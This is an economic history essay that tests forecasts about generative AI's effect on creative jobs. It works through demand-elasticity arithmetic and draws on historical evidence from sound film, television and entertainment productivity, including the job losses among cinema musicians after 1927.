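# What sound film, synthesizers and computer animation did to creative jobs, and what that says about forecasts for generative AI

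## What do the forecasts say, and how can past cases test them?

Film, recorded music and animation have always depended on machines, and the machines have kept changing. In the late 1920s films gained recorded sound, and cinemas no longer needed the orchestras that accompanied silent films. Television followed in the middle of the century. Later, synthesizers and drum machines let one player imitate many instruments, while photocopiers and then computers took over much of the tracing and colouring that animation studios had done by hand. People predicted that these changes would ruin those who did the old work and bring plenty to everybody else. People now make the same two forecasts about generative AI, meaning models that produce images, video, sound or text from a prompt or an example.

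As of late 2026, forecasts about AI and creative jobs include both warnings and reassurances. *Rewriting Hollywood's digital script*, from the UCI School of Social Ecology, describes a panel at which scholars and union leaders laid out the threats that AI poses to entertainment work. In *Skydance Bets On AI To Help Reduce Its $87 Billion Debt Burden*, Lang (2026) reports that David Ellison, who heads the studio company Skydance, promises that AI will make filmmaking faster and cheaper without replacing artists.

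Stripped down, the forecasts amount to two propositions:

1. Generative AI will sharply cut the total labour used in film, music and animation.
2. Generative AI will greatly multiply the amount of film, music and animation that people make.

Neither claim can be tested until its unit is defined. The labour claim should be measured in paid work across the whole industry. A studio that makes one film with half the crew does not confirm it, because the other half may be working on a second film. The content claim is most naturally measured in films, songs or hours released. This differs from measuring spectator-hours, each of which is one person watching for one hour. A song that nobody plays adds to the number of songs released but not to spectator-hours.

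### Output times labour per unit

The two claims can be true together, because employment is a product:

employment = output × labour per unit

Employment equals output multiplied by labour per unit, which is the hours of work that one film, song or hour of entertainment takes. Suppose a tool removes 95 per cent of the labour in a film and studios respond by making ten times as many films. Employment then falls to 10 × 0.05, or half its old level. If the tool removes only half the labour and output triples, employment rises by 50 per cent. This equation is true by definition, so forecasting employment with it also requires an assumption about how output responds to labour per unit. The usual assumption is that saving labour lowers the price of a film, and a lower price raises sales. How much sales rise depends on the price elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 2, a 1 per cent price cut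 raises sales by about 2 per cent.

If a tool halves the labour needed to make a film, and labour is 60 per cent of the cost, the cost falls by 30 per cent. If the studio passes the whole saving on to buyers, the price falls to 0.7 of its old level. With a constant price elasticity of demand e, sales become 0.7^(−e) times their old level, and employment becomes 0.5 × 0.7^(−e) times its old level. The table sets all the old levels at 100.

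| Elasticity (e) | Output | Employment | Employment if labour were the whole cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 60 | 71 |
| 1 | 143 | 71 | 100 |
| 1.94 | 200 | 100 | 192 |
| 3 | 292 | 146 | 400 |

Employment breaks even at an elasticity of about 1.94. Economists often give the threshold as 1, which applies when labour is the only cost, as in the last column. Halving labour then halves the price, and an elasticity of 1 is enough to double sales. The smaller labour's share of the cost, the higher the elasticity needed. At a labour share of 30 per cent, the same tool lowers the price by only 15 per cent, and employment is maintained only if the elasticity is about 4.3.

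The example is also sobering for the content claim. A 30 per cent price cut yields ten times as many films only at an elasticity of about 6.5. Forecasts of vast abundance therefore need either much deeper cuts in cost than this or buyers who are extraordinarily sensitive to price. (They could also come true through people who make things for no pay, whose output never passes through a market.)

The effect on employment depends heavily on whether studios pass the saving on to buyers through lower prices. Ellison's plan, as Lang describes it, would cut $6 billion from annual costs at a company with $87 billion of debt, and any of that saving that goes to lenders will not lower the price of watching a film. If the studio in the example kept half of its saving, then at an elasticity of 1.94 employment would fall to 69 per cent of its old level instead of holding steady.

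*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) reaches a similar result with a more detailed computer simulation of a labour market in which firms can hire either people or AI workers. At a demand elasticity of 1.5, the arrival of AI raises unemployment by 7.2 percentage points. At 4 the rise is 0.7 points, and at 8 it is too small to distinguish from zero. AI ends up with about a third of the work in each case, so the effect on unemployment depends on whether firms grow enough to keep their people as well. These results follow from the simulation's own assumptions, but they are a reason not to assume that jobs are safe whenever elasticity is above 1.

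### Why the elasticity does not stay put

The hopeful version of this argument is called the Jevons paradox, a nineteenth-century observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, spent much of 2025 warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar work, but by May 2026 he was invoking the paradox, Fortune (2026) reported. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), the paradox holds for labour only if demand responds strongly to price and technology is a poor substitute for the human part of the job. Where technology can easily replace that part, output can grow without the workers.

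Even where both conditions hold, they may not last. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) tries to explain why employment in American textiles, steel and car making rose for decades and then collapsed, although machines were rapidly saving labour throughout. In the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles grew nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth grew a hundredfold. By the identity above, and leaving trade aside, the industry needed more than three times as much labour. Later, employment fell: American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth had over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011.

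Bessen's explanation starts from the different uses that a buyer has for cloth. A first set of clothes is worth a great deal, while curtains are worth buying only if cloth is cheap. At any given price, people buy for all the uses they value above that price. While cloth is dear, most possible uses are still waiting, and a price cut releases a flood of them. Once cloth is cheap, nearly every use is already served and a further cut releases very little. The elasticity therefore starts above 1 and sinks below it, and employment climbs and then falls. Bessen's estimates, which he calls very rough, run as follows:

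| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

The model assumes that price equals the wage divided by output per worker, which makes labour the only cost, so its threshold is exactly 1. It also leaves out close substitutes and new products. It fits the data very closely, but a smooth curve will often fit a century-long trend. The general point holds despite these simplifications. Entertainment has a limit that cloth lacks, because nobody can watch for more than twenty-four hours a day. If audiences were far from that limit in 1930 and are near it in 2026, a labour-saving tool that could have added jobs then could remove them now.

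### Tasks that disappear and tasks that appear

Often a machine takes over a task entirely instead of just making workers faster, and other tasks appear. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) bases its account of automation on these two effects. Displacement is the loss of particular jobs because a machine or program now does the task. Reinstatement is the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage over machines, which always raises the demand for labour. The two effects don't necessarily balance. The paper attributes the slow growth of American employment over the three decades before the study to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. In film, recorded sound eliminated the task of playing music in cinemas and created the task of placing microphones on sets, but most of the people who did the new work were not the musicians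 who had lost the old.

How automating one task affects a job depends on what other tasks the job includes. The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, uses a model in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others, so one botched task spoils the result. Suppose a job has four tasks and a machine takes over one, doing it as well as the worker did. The worker now has a third more time for each of the remaining three, and output rises by a factor of 4/3 cubed, or about 2.4. That figure assumes that quality rises in proportion to time spent, which may not hold, since overworking something can make it worse. His argument about single-task jobs is stronger. Such a job disappears once a machine can do the task, and employers gain the most from automating these jobs because only then do they save the whole wage. Ink-and-paint workers, who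 traced animators' drawings onto transparent sheets and coloured them in, had jobs of this kind, unlike film directors.

This is why a high score for "exposure" to AI, which measures how many of a job's tasks the technology could help with, is not a forecast of job loss. The elasticity argument also applies only to partial automation, because if a machine does everything, no labour is needed however much output grows. Full automation of an occupation has been rare. Of the 271 occupations in the American census of 1950, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance by 2010 was largely due to automation. Bessen expected partial automation to remain the rule for another ten or twenty years because the AI of the late 2010s failed badly at many tasks, but warned that this might not hold for later systems.

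### Copying a performance, or making a new one

The historical cases involve two kinds of technology. Reproduction technologies, such as film, records and broadcasting, let performers sell one performance many times. Production tools, such as synthesizers and animation software, change how people make new works.

The unit in the employment identity differs accordingly. When a singer moves from a hall to a television studio, the song takes as much singing as before, but the labour per spectator-hour falls sharply. Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, notes that successful American entertainers typically played to a few hundred people before television and to about ten times as many afterwards. The best performers can then reach customers who used to settle for local acts, so a few people earn far more and the total number of jobs shrinks. A synthesizer instead reduces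 the hours that go into making a recording, however many people eventually hear it.

Generative AI is mainly a production tool, so evidence from television and records is only indirectly relevant. That evidence can show what happens to performers when audiences have a cheap substitute for them, but not what happens when new works become cheap to make. Sound film is harder to classify because it was a reproduction technology in cinemas, where recordings replaced orchestras, and a production tool in studios.

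### Whose job, and compared with what?

A technology's effect on "jobs" can mean its effect on individual workers, on an occupation or on an industry, and these effects can differ. In the clearest example, which comes from outside the arts, the American telephone company AT&T replaced most of its local operators with mechanical switches between 1920 and 1940, one city at a time. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compared cities that had switched with similar cities that had not. The number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent. Ten years later, women who had been operators before the switch were less likely to be working than comparable operators elsewhere, and those who did work were more often in lower-paying occupations. Yet the employment rate of the young women who came after them did not fall, because offices and restaurants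 hired them, including some in industries that had never employed secretaries before.

The damage to individuals is not always so severe. In *Individual consequences of occupational decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2023) followed Swedish workers whose occupations shrank and found that they lost on average no more than 2 to 5 per cent of their earnings between 1986 and 2013, though some could have lost much more. Counting only dismissals also misses some of the lost employment. In the low-elasticity runs of *Displacement Is Endogenous*, about 60 per cent of it came from people whom firms never hired.

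A convincing test of either claim needs counts from before and after the technology arrived. It also needs a comparison group of similar people or places that the technology had not reached, and a way to account for other causes acting at the same time (confounders), such as a depression or a strike.

Koenig studied the arrival of television stations in the United States. Early stations had to film live and close to their antennas, so a new station changed the market for entertainers in its own area and left other areas largely alone. A station's arrival cut the local employment of entertainers by about 13 per cent. In 1948 the federal regulator discovered an error in its model of how signals travel and froze all new licences for four years. Towns that had been next in line got no station, and their entertainers saw no such fall in employment, which suggests that stations had not simply opened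 where live entertainment was about to decline anyway. After 1956, videotape let producers film nationally and the local effect disappeared, as expected if local filming was the cause.

Evidence about generative AI does not yet come close to this standard. Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, counts more than 200,000 jobs lost in American creative industries in the four years to September 2026, a rate of loss otherwise seen only around the recessions of 2001 and 2008. The count compares employment at the start and end of the period, with no comparison group. Politano adds that media firms are reluctant to disclose their use of AI because they fear the public's reaction and weakening their copyrights. A review from the think tank Brookings points to a bias in the other direction, because executives would rather attribute layoffs to AI than admit that they hired too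 many people after the pandemic. The review also cites Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, who found that job advertisements in AI-exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and who think rising interest rates fit the timing better.

The effect of technology is also hard to isolate in older cases. Sound film spread through American cinemas just as the Great Depression set in, so comparing the number of cinema musicians in 1927 and 1933 cannot separate the effects of the two. Subtracting the Depression's effect would not fully solve the problem. Feigenbaum and Gross found that lost telephone operator jobs tended to outweigh new work in places where the Depression had weakened demand, which suggests that the same technology does more harm when it arrives in a weak economy.

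## Did film and television shrink the work of live performers?

By the time films gained sound in 1927, live theatre in the United States had been losing audiences to silent films for about twenty years. A committee that surveyed Boston's amusements in 1909 found that cinemas, in business for only about three years, offered 52 per cent of the seats on sale in the city each week. A cinema seat cost ten cents and an opera ticket $2, so cinemas would have taken only 15 per cent of the money if every seat in Boston had sold. The economic historian Bakker (2009), in *Time and Productivity Growth in Services*, treats these figures as showing one industry partway through replacing another.

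The touring companies that brought plays to small towns declined first, from around 1905 by Bakker's dating, and big-city theatre followed when sound film arrived. Jack Poggi, a theatre historian whom Bakker quotes, says films first attracted people who had never been to a theatre and then emptied the galleries, the cheapest seats in big-city theatres. Managers switched their buildings to films because films paid better. Poggi is guessing about richer theatregoers, and neither historian compares towns that had a cinema with towns that did not. The evidence that film caused the decline is therefore the timing and the managers' decisions, which are hard to explain if plays were still filling their theatres. Just before sound arrived, Americans spent $3.59 per person on films and $1.33 on theatre.

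### Measuring entertainment by the hour

Bakker compares 1900, before cinema took off, with 1938, before television, to find out how much work film created and destroyed. The comparison covers theatre, opera, concerts, vaudeville (variety shows), burlesque and cinema, with output measured in spectator-hours. A 500-seat theatre that puts on a two-hour show produces 1,000 spectator-hours, and sells 800 of them if 80% of the seats are full.

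Employment and spending are both misleading measures of entertainment output. Statisticians have often used the number of workers to measure a service's output, but by that measure output per worker can never grow. Spending understates growth when prices fall. The real price of an hour's entertainment fell from 61 cents to 10 cents (in 1938 dollars), so spending rose fairly modestly while the time people spent watching rose enormously. People who went to shows spent 0.7 per cent of their leisure time on them in 1900 and 3.1 per cent in 1938, while the share of wages they spent on them fell from 0.73 to 0.61 per cent. Bakker also argues that entertainments compete above all for people's time, since people can pay someone to do their laundry but not to watch a film for them.

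Measured in spectator-hours, output rose from 249 million in 1900 to 7,038 million in 1938, or by 9.2 per cent a year. Output per hour of labour rose from about 1.3 spectator-hours to 19.5.

Growth accounting divides this growth among its sources. It starts by assuming a formula for output:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital such as theatres and projectors, and L is labour. The exponent α is the share of the industry's income that goes to the owners of capital, which Bakker puts at a quarter. In growth rates the formula becomes a sum:

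growth of Y = growth of A + α × growth of K + (1 − α) × growth of L

For example, hours of labour grew by about 1.6 per cent a year, and three-quarters of that gives the 1.17 points in the table below. Economists call A total factor productivity. They cannot observe it, so they calculate it as the growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour. Bakker also allows for workers' additional schooling.

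| Percentage points of growth a year, 1900–1938 | All entertainment | Live only |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 1.22 | −0.17 |
| Hours of labour | 1.17 | −2.58 |
| Workers' schooling | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Total factor productivity | 5.90 | 0.60 |
| Output | 9.19 | −1.24 |

Almost two-thirds of the growth is in the residual, as one would expect when a single performance can play in thousands of halls. In *How Motion Pictures Industrialized Entertainment* (2012), the published version of the study, Bakker finds that productivity grew faster in entertainment than in any manufacturing industry. That ranking depends on measuring output in spectator-hours, which count an hour of cheap film and an hour of opera equally. When Bakker values output by its price relative to other goods, it grows by only 4.2 per cent a year and the residual falls to 0.9. Anyone who thinks the opera was worth more will lean towards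 the lower figure.

### Twenty-eight times the output, less than twice the work

The estimates of labour do not depend on how one values an hour of film. They come from the detailed tables in Bakker:

| | 1900 | 1938 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectator-hours sold (millions) | 249 | 7,038 | ×28 |
| Hours of labour (millions) | 200 | 360 | +80% |
| Hours of labour, live only (millions) | 200 | 53 | −74% |
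| Full-time workers or equivalent | 68,000 | 205,000 | ×3 |
| US population (millions) | 76 | 130 | +71% |

Hours of work in entertainment rose by 80 per cent between 1900 and 1938 while the population rose by 71 per cent, so the industry used about 5 per cent more labour per American in 1938 than in 1900. In the employment identity, output rose to 28.3 times its 1900 level and labour per spectator-hour fell to 0.064 of its 1900 level, so hours of work rose to 1.8 times their 1900 level. Someone in 1900 who correctly foresaw the 94 per cent cut in labour per spectator-hour, but assumed that people would watch only as much as before, would have predicted that nearly all of the industry's work would disappear.

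The number of jobs grew faster than the number of hours, because the average American working year fell from 2,938 hours to 1,756. (Bakker had no figures for hours in entertainment itself and used the national averages.)

Live entertainment's output fell by 38 per cent and its hours of labour by 74 per cent, which left it with about 30,000 full-time workers. The film industry had 175,000, but only about 33,000 of them worked in production, and not all of those performed. So total hours kept up with population, while performing became a much smaller part of the work. The number of actors per 100,000 Americans climbed steeply until cinema appeared, then stopped growing.

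Demand held the total up. The average American watched 3.3 hours of paid entertainment in 1900 and 54.2 in 1938. Bakker concludes that people watched more because they were richer, not because watching had become cheaper. Real wages nearly tripled over the same years. Bakker also adds to the ticket price the wage that a spectator could have earned in the same hour, and this full cost was 88 cents in both years. If the fall in ticket prices alone had caused the increase, the price elasticity would be about 1.6.

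That goes a little too far. With 1938 wages and 1900 ticket prices, the full cost of a night out would have been $1.39, so cheap tickets did stop rising wages from making it more expensive. Still, much of the industry's new work came from a long rise in incomes that film did very little to cause. We should not expect the same result from a tool that cut labour per unit as deeply in a stagnant economy.

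### How rough are the figures?

The figures for 1900 involve much guesswork. The census counted 57,777 people in entertainment that year, but included only managers and creative workers. Bakker subtracted people in non-theatrical amusements, using their share in the 1910 census, and added practical workers in the same proportion as in 1930. He also used 1930 data to add people whom the census had listed under other industries, then converted the total to full-time workers using a ratio from 1938. To estimate output, he projected spending back from 1909 and divided it by an average price, assuming that half of all tickets were for first-class shows.

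Bakker judges that an error of 10,000 people either way in the 1900 workforce figure would not much affect the findings. That is true of productivity, because it rose so much, but not of employment. With 10,000 fewer workers in 1900, hours of labour per American would have risen by about 21 per cent by 1938, and with 10,000 more they would have fallen by about 7 per cent.

Wherever the evidence was doubtful, Bakker chose the estimate that would make productivity growth look smaller, so he used low estimates of labour for 1900 and high ones for 1938. This tends to exaggerate the growth of work. The Depression has the opposite effect, because the industry was still running below capacity in 1938. On balance, the figures support the claim that hours of work roughly kept pace with population, but they are too weak to show that work per head rose.

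### The quartet and the cinema

Live entertainment also sold more per hour of labour, 2.9 spectator-hours in 1938 against 1.2 in 1900. Baumol and Bowen (1966), in *Performing Arts*, famously argued that live performance cannot raise its productivity as other industries do, so such a rise should hardly be possible. Their best-known example, reproduced in New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*, is a 45-minute Schubert quartet. It takes four players a total of three hours of labour, and no invention has reduced that. Elsewhere, machines raise output per hour, and wages rise with it. Concert promoters must raise wages too, or players will eventually take other jobs, so concerts keep getting more expensive relative to everything else. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. At the average American wage, three hours of playing cost 81 cents in 1900 and $2.34 in 1938, adjusted for inflation.

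Economists have proposed various ways to reduce the labor cost of live performance. VoxEU's *How William Baumol Created Cultural Economics* pokes fun at them with the example of a pianist playing a Beethoven quartet alone. This would require three fewer musicians, but the audience would not hear the quartet they came for.

Bakker objects to how Baumol and Bowen measure output and define the market. He counts three hours of playing as an input, which yields vastly more entertainment on film than in a hall. Baumol and Bowen knew what film and recording could do, but they treated the performing arts as a separate market. Before 1940, cinema and live shows competed for the same audience, much of which went to vaudeville and burlesque, which Baumol and Bowen did not study. Bakker compares judging entertainment by the theatres that survived to judging the textile industry by the village tailor.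 He thinks treating the markets as separate was reasonable by the 1960s, because the surviving live shows were the ones least like films, such as Broadway musicals and subsidised avant-garde plays.

Both sides can be right, because if live shows keep getting more expensive and audiences accept recordings instead, the cost disease speeds up the move to recordings. The rise in live output per hour doesn't refute Baumol and Bowen either, since a quartet that plays to 900 people instead of 400 sells more spectator-hours without playing any faster. *Structural Change and the Growth Contribution of Services* (Bakker, 2007) finds in a tentative calculation that growing cities could account for all of the growth in live entertainment's total factor productivity.

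The price of live shows fits the cost disease less well. It should have risen in real terms, but by Bakker's estimates it fell from 61 cents an hour to 37 cents. However, the later figure is based on the assumption that tickets outside Broadway cost a third of the Broadway price, so the fall is weak evidence against the cost disease.

### Why the best performers take the audience

Film also changed how performers shared the work that was left. At nineteen, Charlie Chaplin played three London music halls in a night, about as many as anyone could get to. About five years later, his films were showing in thousands of cinemas at once. His pay rose from $150 a week in 1913 to $10,000 in 1916.

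In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained incomes like this by two conditions, described in the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly Competitive Superstars*. The first is that lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent. Koenig, whose television study tests the theory, told the American Economic Association that two mediocre comedians are not nearly as rewarding as one good show. The second is joint consumption, meaning that reproduction technologies let one performance serve many people at little extra cost. Almost everyone can then hear the best singer, and most will choose her even if the next best is only slightly worse.

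Koenig puts this into a formula in which a show's revenue is proportional to (s × t)^(1/φ), where s is the size of the stage, t is the performer's talent and φ measures how hard it is to reach a large audience. Suppose one performer is 10 per cent more talented than another and therefore gets a stage twice the size. If φ is 1, her show earns 2.2 times as much as the other performer's. If new technology lowers φ to 0.5, it earns 4.8 times as much, although neither performer has changed. The model predicts more performers on extremely high pay, with the largest gains at the very top, but fewer jobs on middling pay and fewer jobs altogether, as people whose earnings fall too far leave for other work.

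Economists disagree about whether stars owe their position to talent. Rosen argues that they do. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, argues that a star need not be better than other performers if audiences like to watch whoever everybody else is watching. Either mechanism could concentrate incomes once technology lets one performer reach everybody.

### What local television stations did

Koenig's test relies on the fact that early television stations had to film locally. It uses census records on actors, musicians, dancers, athletes and other entertainers in 722 local labour markets between 1940 and 1970. Koenig compares changes in places that gained a station with changes in places that did not, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes permanent differences between places and national trends in each occupation.

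Before television, about 4 per cent of local entertainers earned enough to be among the best-paid 1 per cent of Americans. A local television station roughly doubled that share, adding 4 percentage points. The number of entertainers between the 95th and 99th percentiles of American pay rose by about half, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The number fell between the 25th and 90th percentiles and rose in the lowest-paid quarter. This is close to what the model predicts.

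Koenig traced performers listed in a 1950 television who's who to their 1940 census records and found that roughly 60 per cent had already been in the top tenth of earners. Television evidently added to the success of people who were already doing well. This does not settle the argument between Rosen and Adler, since high pay in 1940 could have reflected fame as easily as talent.

Local stardom did not always last. Korla Pandit, an organist in a jewelled turban, had a popular show on the Los Angeles station KTLA, but tried and failed to become famous nationally. By the 1960s he was reportedly teaching piano and playing at shopping mall openings.

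Stars' pay also depended on employers competing for them. In an earlier version of the study, Koenig found that top pay barely rose where only one station was hiring. Overall, stars' pay rose by about 22 cents for each additional dollar of their market value.

The losses spread further than the gains, because only places where stations filmed gained stars, while viewers could stay at home wherever the signal reached. Entertainers' employment fell by an estimated 13 per cent across the places with a signal, but the margin of error is wide, from a loss of about 1 per cent to one of about 22 per cent. The licensing freeze does not settle the matter, because Koenig's estimate for the places left without a signal is also consistent with a loss of up to 10 per cent. The employment result is therefore weaker than the result for top pay, where the same check is much more precise.

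Records from more than 4,000 county fairs also show that where television arrived, spending on grandstand shows, the part of a fair most like television, fell significantly. Spending on sweets and rides held up, which makes it less likely that the fall happened because those areas were becoming poorer or losing interest in fairs.

Nationally, the number of entertainers stayed fairly steady between 1940 and 1970, while employment in other leisure work, such as bars and restaurants, grew quickly. Comparing only the totals for those two years would miss the jobs lost to television.

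## Who lost and who gained work when sound films arrived?

Cinema had created the jobs that its musicians lost to recorded sound. Before films became popular, theatres employed hardly a tenth of the professional players in the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), the main musicians' union in the United States and Canada, according to *President Weber's Annual Report* (Weber, 1931). By the start of 1928 they employed about a third of some 60,000 professionals, or roughly 20,000 people. Joseph Weber, the union's president, recalled that the first cinemas tried to do without music but lost too much of their glamour. Thousands of small cinemas then opened, and for a few years there were far too few organists, though there were plenty by the time recorded music arrived.

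Recorded music harmed cinema musicians more than recorded speech did. A sound projector played a recording in step with the picture, from either a disc or the film itself, and the recording could carry an orchestra as easily as an actor's voice. A studio paid its orchestra once, and any cinema with the equipment could then play the score at every showing. *Don Juan*, which opened in August 1926, had no spoken dialogue, but its recorded score was enough to make a cinema pianist unnecessary. *Labor Troubles*, a history of Hollywood's workforce during the change to sound, describes how Fox and Warner Bros. also recorded overtures and music to play as audiences entered and left.

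Sound equipment spread quickly. In August 1927 the country had 140 sound machines. The number of cinemas that could show sound films reached 1,300 by January 1929 and 13,128 (out of 21,993) by January 1931.

### Ten thousand jobs in two years

The best national count of the losses comes from a union tax. Every working AFM member had to pay 2 per cent of their income into a defence fund, so the treasurer knew how many members were earning money in theatres. The federal Bureau of Labor Statistics used the treasurer's figures in August 1931, in a preliminary study of how technology was changing jobs in entertainment.

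| Fiscal year | Theatre musicians paying the tax | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1928–29 | 19,780 | |
| 1929–30 | 13,860 | −5,920 |
| 1930–31 | 9,795 | −4,065 |

The Bureau gave the total loss as 9,885, and *The Birth of the Talkies*, a history of early sound film, repeats that number, but the subtraction gives 9,985. Either way, the number of theatre musicians in the union fell by half in two years. The New York branch had a similar decline, from 3,200 members working in theatres in 1928 to 1,500 in 1931.

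Almost all the musicians who lost work had played in cinemas that showed only films. These cinemas had employed one to seven musicians each and dismissed them when they installed sound, and they far outnumbered the other kinds. Cinemas that combined films with vaudeville had between 7 and about 40 players. The grandest cinemas, such as the Roxy in New York, had orchestras of 50 to 75 that gave a concert and accompanied variety acts as well as playing for the film. The Bureau found that neither of these two kinds cut its orchestra when it installed sound, because the stage show still needed one.

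The evidence supports a loss of about 10,000 jobs among union members up to the middle of 1931. Popular accounts often put the loss at 22,000, but it is unclear where that number comes from, and it does not fit the tax figures. It exceeds the number of union members who worked in theatres before sound, and nearly 10,000 of them were still paying the tax in 1930–31. The higher number might be about right for a longer period or a wider group, since almost 9,000 cinemas still had no sound equipment in January 1931, and the tax missed most small-town musicians, who did not belong to a union. The tax figures also start a little late, as *Labor Troubles* reports that as many as 2,600 theatre musicians were already looking for work by the end of 1928.

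### Washington, theatre by theatre

The Bureau followed this with a closer study of one city, Washington, D.C., published in November 1931. It chose Washington because every cinema there had changed to sound, and because it believed the Depression had hurt the city less than any other of its size. Its investigator counted the musicians in each cinema before and after the change. Washington's cinemas were segregated, so the Bureau listed those for white and Black audiences separately. The table groups its figures for permanent musicians by what the cinemas offered.

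| Cinemas | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, with stage shows (3) | 78 | 61 | −22% |
| White, films only (33) | 92 | 9 | −90% |
| Black, films only (12) | 23 | 2 | −91% |

The Bureau's main finding was that 60 per cent of the musicians in white cinemas and 91 per cent of those in Black cinemas lost their jobs. (The first figure includes eight relief players, whom the table leaves out.) The gap arose because three of the white cinemas were big theatres with stage shows that kept most of their orchestras, and there was no Black cinema of that kind. White cinemas that showed only films lost musicians at the same rate as Black cinemas.

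Washington's cinemas installed sound equipment between December 1927 and the middle of 1930, yet the musicians lost their jobs all at once, in October 1930, when the union and the cinema owners signed a new contract. Some cinemas had therefore kept musicians on the payroll for well over two years after they began showing sound films. Anyone who studied Washington in the summer of 1930 would have found sound equipment everywhere but hardly any job losses.

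The count probably misses some lost jobs. A few smaller cinemas closed because they could not afford sound equipment, and the Bureau did not include their musicians.

### How much of this was the Depression?

Cinemas were not in a slump when most of the dismissals of musicians began, so the effect of sound on these jobs can be partly separated from that of the Depression. In July 1929 the general manager of Fox noted that cinemas were doing 30 per cent more business than in 1928, and 1930 was the American film industry's best year up to then. The owners who shed nearly 6,000 musicians between 1928–29 and 1929–30 were therefore not short of customers. Even in August 1931, the Bureau wrote that the Depression had only recently begun to hurt cinemas seriously. *Boom to Bust*, a history of Hollywood's business in these years, treats the arrival of sound and the slump after 1929 as impossible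 to disentangle, which may be right for the studios' finances.

Washington's cinemas with stage shows provide a rough comparison group. They faced the same local economy and signed the same contract as the film-only cinemas, but lost 22 per cent of their musicians instead of 90. If factors other than sound caused the 22 per cent loss, then sound accounts for 68 percentage points of the loss at the film-only cinemas. That is probably too low, because the big theatres with stage shows also had recorded scores by then and may have cut musicians as a result. With only three theatres in the comparison, the exact figure is unreliable, but the economy is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

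The Depression did more harm than sound film to the orchestras that had at first kept their work. In 1922 the trade paper *Billboard* counted nearly 1,000 vaudeville theatres in the United States. By 1931 only the Palace in New York still offered first-rank, or "big time", vaudeville. Owners had turned nearly all the rest into cinemas, some of which kept a few live acts. When attendance finally fell, managers cut the acts first to save money, because they believed that audiences came for the film. The musicians and stagehands lost their jobs too.

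Sound film and the Depression both contributed to these job losses, and each made the other's effect worse. Before 1927, a manager who dropped the live acts would still have needed musicians to accompany the film, but afterward the acts were the only reason to keep an orchestra. A musician who lost a vaudeville job in 1931 would probably have kept at least some of that work if either sound or the Depression had not arrived, so such losses can't be divided neatly between the two.

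The decline continued, according to payrolls that cinema companies reported to the federal government. These companies paid stage performers $14.4 million in 1931 and $7.2 million in 1933. The number of musicians and musical directors they employed fell from 1,903 to 1,517, and average pay in this group fell from $3,386 to $1,664.

### Two men in the projection booth

Projectionists gained work from the change. With early sound systems, they had to keep discs in step with the picture and adjust the volume during the show, and a cinema could not open without a projectionist. Most cinemas with a union contract had employed one projectionist and a boy to help him on each silent projector. With sound, they employed two licensed men. The union representing projectionists, stagehands and studio mechanics grew from 24,342 members in 1926 to about 32,000 in 1931, and its president attributed the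 whole increase to projectionists.

The five big cinema chains claimed that sound had created more jobs for projectionists than it had destroyed for musicians. The Bureau had no national figures to check this, but its Washington study gives good reason to doubt it. Before sound, the white cinemas that used union labour employed 103 people in projection, of whom 69 were licensed projectionists and 34 were assistants. Afterwards they employed 107 licensed projectionists. The number of licensed projectionists had risen by more than half, but almost entirely because assistants had been promoted. Projection booths gained only four jobs in total, while orchestras lost more than a hundred. If the same happened in other cities, much of the union's national growth may have come from assistants becoming full projectionists.

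The helpers were still very lucky, as their pay rose from about $15 a week to between $40 and $85. Multiplying the Bureau's staff numbers by its average wages gives a weekly wage bill for projection of about $4,400 before sound and $6,950 after it. Assuming average pay of $60 to $80 a week, the 100 permanent musicians whom the white cinemas dismissed would together have earned $6,000 to $8,000 a week. On these figures, the projectionists gained roughly a third to two-fifths of what the musicians lost.

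Projectionists, who had gained most from sound film, lost some of their gains within about three years as the technology became easier to run. Studios soon issued prints with uniform sound levels, breakdowns became rarer, and most cinemas stopped using discs. Cinema owners noticed that the work now needed less skill. The projectionists' first sound contracts began to expire in August 1930, and in New York they accepted a pay cut of 25 per cent over two years, *Labor Troubles* reports. Across the country, cinema owners saved $18.7 million by laying off stagehands and projectionists or cutting their pay.

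### The new jobs in the studios

Film studios needed musicians to record scores, but very few of them, because one recording could be played in many theatres. Weber estimated that the studios employed about 250 musicians in 1930, or one for every forty who had left the theatres by 1931.

Payroll records make that estimate plausible. Film producers paid musicians and musical directors about $923,000 in 1931, enough to pay 250 people $3,700 each, which was a little more than the average cinema musician earned that year. The money actually covered more than 6,000 engagements at an average of $148, so some players had steady work and many others had only an occasional day.

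Other people in the studios did better. In 1931 producers employed about 100 composers and arrangers and paid them an average of almost $8,600, and George and Ira Gershwin signed a $100,000 contract with Fox for the songs and music of their first sound film. Sound also created jobs for 766 sound engineers and technicians. In March 1930 the sound engineer Carl Dreher warned hopeful technicians that Hollywood had fewer than a thousand sound jobs and that all of them were already filled.

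Producers paid their musicians, composers and sound staff a total of just under $4 million in 1931. Weber estimated that musicians had lost $20 million a year in income since sound arrived. He was an interested party, and the slump caused some of the loss, but his figure is consistent with 10,000 lost jobs at $2,000 a year. The producers' payments therefore came to about a fifth of the musicians' estimated loss, and much of that money went to engineers.

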